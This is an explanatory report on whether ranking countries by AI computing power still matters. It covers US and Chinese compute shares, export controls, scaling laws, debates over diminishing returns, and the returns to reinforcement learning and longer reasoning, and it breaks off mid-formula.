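# Diminishing returns to AI scale, good-enough models and the importance of national computing power

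## Why are countries ranked by computing power, and what would make the ranking matter less?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousands in data centers. Analysts measure it either as a stock of chips or as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) that a job takes. Governments and researchers often rank countries by how much compute they have or can obtain. The United States ranks first by a wide margin and China second, with every other country far behind. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China on the same reasoning, that computing power matters to a country's strength in AI.

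How much the ranking matters depends on how much a country gains from extra compute, and there are two arguments that this gain will soon shrink. One is that adding compute improves what AI can do by less and less. The other is that most of AI's economic value will come from models much less capable than the best ones.

### What compute does

Developers first pre-train a model by running an enormous body of text through it, which it learns to predict. Post-training then makes the model useful, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for successes. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model. It takes little compute for a short answer but a great deal for a long stretch of reasoning or an agent working on a software project overnight. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become a product,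 so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, sorts leading developers' compute into research, training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Many chips can do any of these jobs, so a country's chips can be added into a single total. Because chips differ a lot in performance, analysts first convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and would use more electricity and face more engineering problems as a result.

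H100e is still a crude unit because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which both matter for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal H100e totals could therefore differ a lot in how much AI they can serve.

### Who holds it

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses data from October 2026. The rest of the world has about 18%. The American share is rising and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18% by number, nearly double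 its share of compute, because so many of those chips are less powerful. Epoch could use customs records because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. That total dates quickly, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone Broadcom shipped some 2 million H100e of TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. By comparison, ChinaTalk estimated all the compute available to China at about 2.7 million H100e.

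Production of AI chips is more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a comparison of all American production with Huawei's by another think tank, the Institute for Progress. Measured in units of Nvidia's newer B300, American production is 6.89 million and Huawei's is between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the American figure. "American production" here has to mean chips that American firms design, since the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes.

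### What the export controls try to do

Some of this gap is deliberate. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and deploy frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

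For most of this period the controls mainly restricted shipments, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Chinese firms legally got as much as a quarter of their computing power from such rentals, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 targets these rentals by requiring exporters to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipment. The rule's text, as quoted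 in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), gives a narrower purpose than Morrison Foerster does. It refers to undermining the ability of these companies to *train* advanced models and does not mention running them.

### What the national figures leave out

The first problem with ranking countries by computing power is that capacity can be rented. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not settle who uses it, because many systems are open to remote customers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-built infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. Within the United States, too, the companies that use computing power often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud providers, according to Epoch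 AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

Smuggling is a larger unknown. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made the estimate in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and from evidence on the vendors who resell them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree, and they do overlap substantially. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 1.3 million H100e from other sources, so its total could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

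The data also have smaller gaps. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest chip designers and counts chips on delivery, sometimes well before they are switched on. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk checked the chip count for China by estimating the total workload of the country's AI industry. This gave 2.8 million H100e, close to the 2.7 million from counting chips, though the author concedes that the demand-side method involves more guesswork.

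For these reasons, estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute vary. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, and Epoch's figures of 72% and 10% imply the same. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one. The ratio will also change over time. In the scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the American lead in 2030 ranges from 3 to 17 times, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how fast Chinese chip production grows. The United States ranks ahead of China under every one of these estimates, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

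### From chips to power

The gap in computing power is usually thought to matter because more chips make better models, and better models bring more economic and military power. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes much the same sequence as three levels of competition, in compute, models and applications. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) skips the intermediate steps and says that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Some in Washington went further, believing that the United States could permanently lock in its lead in chips, cloud computing and frontier models, a belief that Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats as hubris.

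The chain is too simple in one respect. Compute buys at least three things, and only one of them is a better model.

People usually rank countries by computing power because a developer with more compute can train a more capable model. But a country's total compute is only a rough guide to how capable its best model is, because no country puts all its chips into one training run. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller gap than the nine-to-one ratio between the two countries.

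A country with more compute can also run more copies of whatever model it has. RAND argued in 2025 that people who worry about Chinese models catching up overlook a tenfold American advantage in the number of "AI workers". Parrack gives an example in which the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If both run equally good models, the United States can run nine times as much AI. If China uses half its unit for research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The arithmetic is right, but it measures the number of copies rather than their value, and a ninth copy is worth as much as the first only if there is still useful work for it to do.

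Finally, compute speeds up research, since a lab can run more experiments at once and set more AI systems to work on them. The return is weaker because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a ninefold advantage would only triple the pace. Rhodium's analysts think the open question is whether AI that builds its own successors would turn such an advantage into a decisive lead or have gradual effects.

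### Two arguments against the ranking

The first argument is about flattening returns.

1. A compute lead matters to a country mainly because it produces a more capable best model.
2. Past some point, each further multiplication of compute adds less capability than the one before.
3. A country with a fraction of the leader's compute can therefore build models that are nearly as good.
4. So the compute ranking says little about who will have the better AI.

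The word "multiplication" matters in the second premise. Suppose that capability rises by one equal step with every tenfold increase in compute. Returns are then diminishing, since each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. Yet a country with ten times its rival's compute stays one step ahead, however much compute both have. The gap closes only if the steps themselves shrink, as they would if capability were approaching a ceiling. Evidence that progress takes more and more compute is therefore not enough to show that the country behind will catch up. Measurement has to settle which curve fits, and researchers have tried to do part of this with scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's performance.

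The second argument is about good-enough models, which are below the frontier but do a given job so well that a better model would add little for the buyer.

1. Most of the economic value of AI comes from jobs for which such a level of quality exists.
2. Models below the frontier have reached that level for most of these jobs, or soon will.
3. Countries with little compute can get these models, by training their own or by downloading open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free for anyone to run.
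4. So most of the economic value of AI is within reach of countries far down the ranking.

Stanford HAI reports that a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers selected its training data carefully. This supports the argument that smaller models can be good enough more than the argument that returns to scale are diminishing, since Grok 4's successors may still improve. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers, short of chips and encouraged by Beijing, are already competing on things other than having the best model.

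Either argument could hold without the other. Capability gains could flatten while the small remaining difference between models still decides who finds a software flaw first and who gets hacked, which would make the leading model extremely valuable. Alternatively, every tenfold increase in compute could keep producing a large improvement, but a company that needs its invoices sorted would have no use for it. If most customers are like that company, most spending would go to cheaper models even as the frontier kept advancing quickly.

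If returns to scale flattened, having more chips would no longer give a country much better models. Good-enough models would matter for a different reason, which is that better models would add little economic power even if a country could build them. Those better models would keep most of their military value, since an army may care about being slightly better than its opponent, while a company automating its invoices only needs a model that can do the task.

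Neither argument covers the number of copies of a model that a country can run. If every country has much the same model, the number of copies each can run becomes one of the main differences left, as RAND and Parrack both argue. To dismiss the ranking, a critic would need a further premise, perhaps that running models becomes so cheap that every country can run as many as it needs. The arguments also only partly undermine the claim that more compute speeds up research. Returns may flatten for today's methods, but a lab with more compute for experiments has a better chance of finding methods whose returns don't flatten.

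By Wang's figures, the United States has about seven times China's compute, and its labs lead by six to nine months. These figures don't settle how much the ranking matters. People who believe returns are flattening can argue that a huge advantage in chips has produced only a small one in models. Defenders of the ranking can reply that months are a long time in a field moving this fast, or that most of the extra chips were never used to train the best model.

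## Does ten times more training compute still buy a better model?

Ten times more training compute still produces a better model. Researchers can estimate how much better the model will be at predicting text, but not which new abilities it will gain.

### The scaling law

Developers use loss to measure how well a pre-trained model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability. It is 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, which some developers call log-perplexity.

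A scaling law connects this number to compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write it as

L = A · C^(−α) + L₀

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP, assuming that the developer splits it well between a bigger model and more text. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows, and A fixes the scale. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, values that go back to a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, best known for a model called Chinchilla.

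Multiplying compute (C) by ten cuts the reducible loss to 10^(−0.155), or about 70%, of its previous value. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.991 | |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
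| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

For comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The exponent is small partly because extra compute has to cover both a larger model and more data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, so ten times more compute trains a model only about three times as large on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. The exponent for compute is the product of these two exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.154.

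Weng (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line is easy to extend far beyond the data, but researchers disagree about its slope. A 2020 version of the law had an exponent of 0.057, which means that halving the reducible loss would take around 190,000 times the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. The 30% reduction is best treated as a rule of thumb.

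It gives a first idea of how much a lead in compute improves a model. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If both labs used the same methods and put the same share of their chips into one training run, the American model would have about 18% less reducible loss. With seven times the compute, the reduction would be 26%.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

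People who say that AI has reached diminishing returns may mean that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The last column of the table shows that this is true, but it has been true for as long as scaling laws have existed. Others may mean that new models do worse than the scaling law predicts. That would be a new development, and it would suggest that the method is breaking down.

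Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, that only a shortfall against the known power laws should count as evidence that scaling is breaking down. People often mistake ordinary diminishing returns for a breakdown. If the latest model cost ten times as much as the one before and is only a little better, scaling could still be following the power laws exactly.

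Ordinary diminishing returns are still severe. Under the scaling law, halving the reducible loss takes 90 times as much compute, and few industries would be pleased to pay that much more to halve a defect. AI developers accepted it because early training runs were so cheap that they had room to spend far more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, enough to halve the reducible loss each time. Revenue from a better model can also rise much faster than its loss falls, so a company can keep making money despite the diminishing returns, at least until it can't get more chips or investment.

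### Why small falls in loss can bring large gains

In the table, total loss drops by only about 2% between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But loss is an average over all words, most of which even a weak model predicts well. The average can hide larger gains on the hard words, which depend on knowing an obscure fact or following an argument. Gundlach and colleagues describe larger models as mastering narrower and less common abilities, which barely change the average. By their figures, GPT-3's loss was only 16% lower than GPT-2's (4.36 against 5.16), yet given a few examples, GPT-3 could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not.

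Small improvements also compound over a long answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose an answer needs T tokens (words or pieces of words), all of which must be right, and the model's reducible loss per token is L. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−L·T). A 300-token solution with a reducible loss of 0.01 per token therefore has a 5% chance of being correct. Ten times the compute raises that chance to 12%, and further tenfold steps raise it to 23%, 36% and 49%. The model goes from rarely succeeding at the task to succeeding about half the time, even though its loss follows the same smooth curve throughout.

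As the calculation continues, the scores flatten, rising from 84% to 89% and then to 92% in later steps. The model's error rate still falls by nearly 30% with each step, but the gains in percentage points shrink because a score cannot exceed 100%. Scores on any fixed test will flatten in this way once models get most of it right, and scores on real tests often flatten earlier because some of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

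An early report by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, found that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. It projected about 80% for $1 billion. CSET called these sharply diminishing returns, but the first step cut the failure rate from 35% to 25%, leaving 71% of the failures, almost exactly what one would expect from the scaling law. By the time the report came out, record pass rates had already exceeded its projections because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

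Test scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakens the statistical link between performance and scale. A disappointing score on one such test is therefore weak evidence that a larger training run failed.

### The "scaling wall" of 2025

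Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, to argue that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve rises steeply, then flattens toward a limit near 95%. On the curve, a tenfold increase in compute around 10^25 FLOP still adds about 12 percentage points, but the second tenfold increase after that adds less than one.

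Scores on any exam with a maximum would flatten like this even if models kept improving, so the wall may be a limit of MMLU-Pro and not of AI. Two anchor points are not enough to distinguish these cases. Shukla also treats a 90% score as a proxy for human-level general intelligence. This makes the ceiling look more meaningful than it is, because a model can score 90% on an exam and still be unable to complete a week-long software project.

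Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. The value used, 0.34, is Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, and it makes compute look more productive than it is under the scaling law the paper relies on. Shukla estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute, and presents this as a poor return for five points. But that improvement halves the number of wrong answers, which should take about 90 times the compute under the scaling law.

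Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability without a ceiling, by combining many tests of different difficulty into one scale. Fogelson and colleagues report that the underlying measure of capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If that is the right scale, a lead in training compute keeps its value even though the difference in loss shrinks.

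### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, journalists reported that scaling was dead because AI companies were no longer getting enough improvement from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this, as many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released that summer, was the first GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor.

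OpenAI's shortage of chips and the discovery of a cheaper way to improve models explain much of this, without any failure of the scaling law. Another hundredfold step would have meant a pre-training run of about 10^27 FLOP. By You's estimate, that would have needed at least 200,000 of the company's roughly 500,000 processors, and likely more. They would have been busy for months, while customers and researchers also needed them. Developers had also found that reasoning methods offered, at the time, similar gains to larger pre-training runs for a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

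Neither explanation proves that the law held, because a company could have been short of chips and also disappointed with the results it got from them. OpenAI has since published data that help settle whether the law held.

### What developers reported in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text well, so loss is a central measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026) reports that an unreleased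 model has reached 0.732. These figures can't be compared with those in the table above, because loss depends on the text each developer tests on.

On OpenAI's curve, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR. The post fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Twelve days after OpenAI's release, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that Anthropic's curve also falls over time.

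The flat stretch fits the chip-shortage explanation well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was the big, disappointing GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The one time OpenAI spent far more on pre-training in those years, it did get a better predictor of text, but the product didn't justify the cost when post-training could improve smaller models so cheaply. Post-training also explains the gap between Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and the late-2024 headlines, since GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

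The cause of the steep fall in 2026 is harder to identify. If training compute grows fivefold every year, the scaling law predicts that reducible loss will fall by about 22% a year, with no bend. A bend needs some other cause, perhaps a jump in compute as new data centers opened, or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute in place of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its models' loss is above or below what the law predicts. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code would lower the loss on that text without improving the model equally at everything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the poor returns to scaling, suspects that the bend is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but concedes that the test set is small, and that a change in how models split text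 into tokens may have affected the older figures.

Better methods and data can produce large gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4 used, so the factors may be different for frontier models.

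Magic, a small AI developer, does publish loss against compute. In its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), four runs at roughly tenfold intervals, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on private code. The improvements were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. If they had kept shrinking at the same rate, the last would have been about 0.017. The last improvement was also unusually small on research papers and mathematics. This is weak evidence of the newsworthy kind of diminishing returns. The code, paper and mathematics results all come from the same final run, and Magic labels its runs only by order of magnitude, so the intervals may not be equal. The final run still beat every open-weight base model that Magic tested.

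This evidence gives no good reason to think that frontier models are doing worse than the scaling law predicts, though only the developers have the data to rule that out. A bigger limitation is that the law doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, not far below what OpenAI has already reached.

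### Data, money and power

The law also assumes that developers can keep increasing the inputs. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months and raises the cost of training sixfold. Halving the reducible loss through compute alone takes nearly three years and raises the cost about 30-fold.

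Developers may run out of good text before they run out of money. Once a developer has used all the good text available, a larger budget can pay only for a bigger model or more passes over the same data, and with ordinary methods the model eventually begins to memorize. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found that loss keeps falling on a fixed body of text if the developer changes the training recipe. The new recipe is to train much larger models for more passes, do more to keep them from memorizing, and average the predictions of several models. A shortage of text therefore need not stop progress, but the paper's most striking projections reach 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Grok 4, and nobody has tested the recipe near that scale.

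Power and construction limit how fast the largest training runs can grow. The biggest AI data centers now draw close to a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of today's largest, Colossus 2. Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and calculates that longer runs make little economic sense because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods.

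Epoch AI thinks these trends can continue through 2030, but one of its own figures makes that look difficult. The computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of frontier training runs, so the largest runs would have to use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. If training compute slowed to the same 2.5-fold growth, each tenfold increase would still improve models as much as the law predicts, but it would take two and a half years instead of 17 months.

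## Does compute spent on reasoning and post-training still pay off?

Compute spent after pre-training still makes models better, especially at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but it is no longer cheap. In 2024 and 2025, developers used so little compute on reinforcement learning (RL) that they could increase it tenfold several times over without adding much to the cost of a model. Once RL takes a large share of the training budget, whether more of it is worth the cost depends on how much each further tenfold increase improves the model, and developers publish little about that.

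### How trial and error trains a model to reason

RL starts with a pre-trained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version:

1. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, each time writing out its reasoning before it answers.
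2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward of each one.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.
5. The model moves on to new problems, and later returns to the old ones.

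Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Attempts that split a problem into parts or catch a mistake succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common without anyone showing the model how to reason. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, they all count for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

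The method uses a lot of compute for what it teaches. In this setup, an attempt can run to 14,000 tokens, and the model gets a single score for all of them, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from pre-training. However, RL can help a model surpass the people it learned from, because it rewards any solution that works, including ones that appear nowhere in the training text.

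### How longer reasoning buys better answers

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has very little to work with if it must answer a hard problem at once. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more computation and lets it build on what it has already written. Reasoning that is thirty times as long needs about thirty times the inference compute, and somebody pays for that compute again with every question, while a developer pays for training only once.

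Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early Anthropic reasoning model, with the older Sonnet that was probably its base. Ord estimated how much better than the base model the reasoning model would have done if it had written no more than the base model. Ord credited that part of the improvement to RL and the rest to longer reasoning.

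| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style math) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the improvement to RL and half to longer reasoning. They treated the reasoning model with its thinking switched off as a measure of RL alone, but even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the base model. Ord's correction is fair, though the table makes RL look less important than it was. The base model could not have used thirty times as many tokens to the same effect, because RL taught the model how to use them. Most of the points in the third column required both RL and the extra tokens.

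### Ord's estimate of the returns

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Over the hundredfold range each chart covers, the score rose from about 33% to about 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to about 80% with more inference compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

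Expressed as odds, the rise in score from 20% to 80% is a sixteenfold improvement, from 1:4 to 4:1. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by four, and each tenfold increase in RL compute doubled them.

Ord checked the estimate against later models. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. That is again roughly a doubling of the odds per tenfold increase. With about ten times the RL compute of o1, o3 needed only a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the estimate implies. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this check is weaker because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times the RL compute of o3.

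The poor rate of return on RL hardly mattered to developers at first, because RL made up such a small part of total compute. It quickly starts to matter as RL's share grows.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
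| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

If Ord is right, each row improves the odds of a right answer by the same factor, but the later rows cost far more. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had already reached the third row. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and he expected perhaps another jump or two from RL before the cheap gains ended.

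He also estimated how much RL it would take to match one of the hundredfold increases in pre-training compute behind the GPT models up to GPT-4. Ord cites Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who both found that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. By Ord's estimate, matching that would take a millionfold increase in RL. For a model like Grok 4, such a run would use as much electricity as the world produces in about five years. Longer reasoning would then be the only kind of scaling left, and Ord regards it as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

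At these rates, a lab with more compute gains more from letting its model reason longer than from extra RL. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. On a test where the Chinese lab's model scores 50%, the American lab's model should score about 59% if the lab puts its whole advantage into RL, or about 68% if it instead lets the same model reason 3.5 times as long. A country with more chips can therefore run more copies of a model, or run the same number and get better answers from each.

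### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that RL works largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. It doubts the figure of 10,000 because Ord estimated two slopes from a handful of points on one company's charts, which didn't show the absolute amounts of compute. Scaling trends also often depend on details that only the developer knows.

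The slope also depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, which was common at the time. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the result may not carry over. If it did, it would eliminate the difference Ord found, because RL with twice the slope would improve as much as inference with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost almost nothing, and that developers have probably built better and more varied training tasks since.

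RL also has some benefits that no amount of inference can match. A model may fail a long software task however many tokens it generates, then succeed after more RL. Epoch AI expects costs to fall, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

These objections weaken Ord's exchange rate more than his cost arithmetic. Even if the slope were much steeper, a developer whose RL budget already equals its pre-training budget would have to spend 5.5 times as much in total for the next tenfold increase in RL compute, and about nine times that new total for the one after.

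### An S-shaped curve with a movable ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, produced far more data than OpenAI's charts contain. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, and their largest run took 100,000. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, and tested it on 1,000 others that they had held back. Its success rate followed this curve:

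R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

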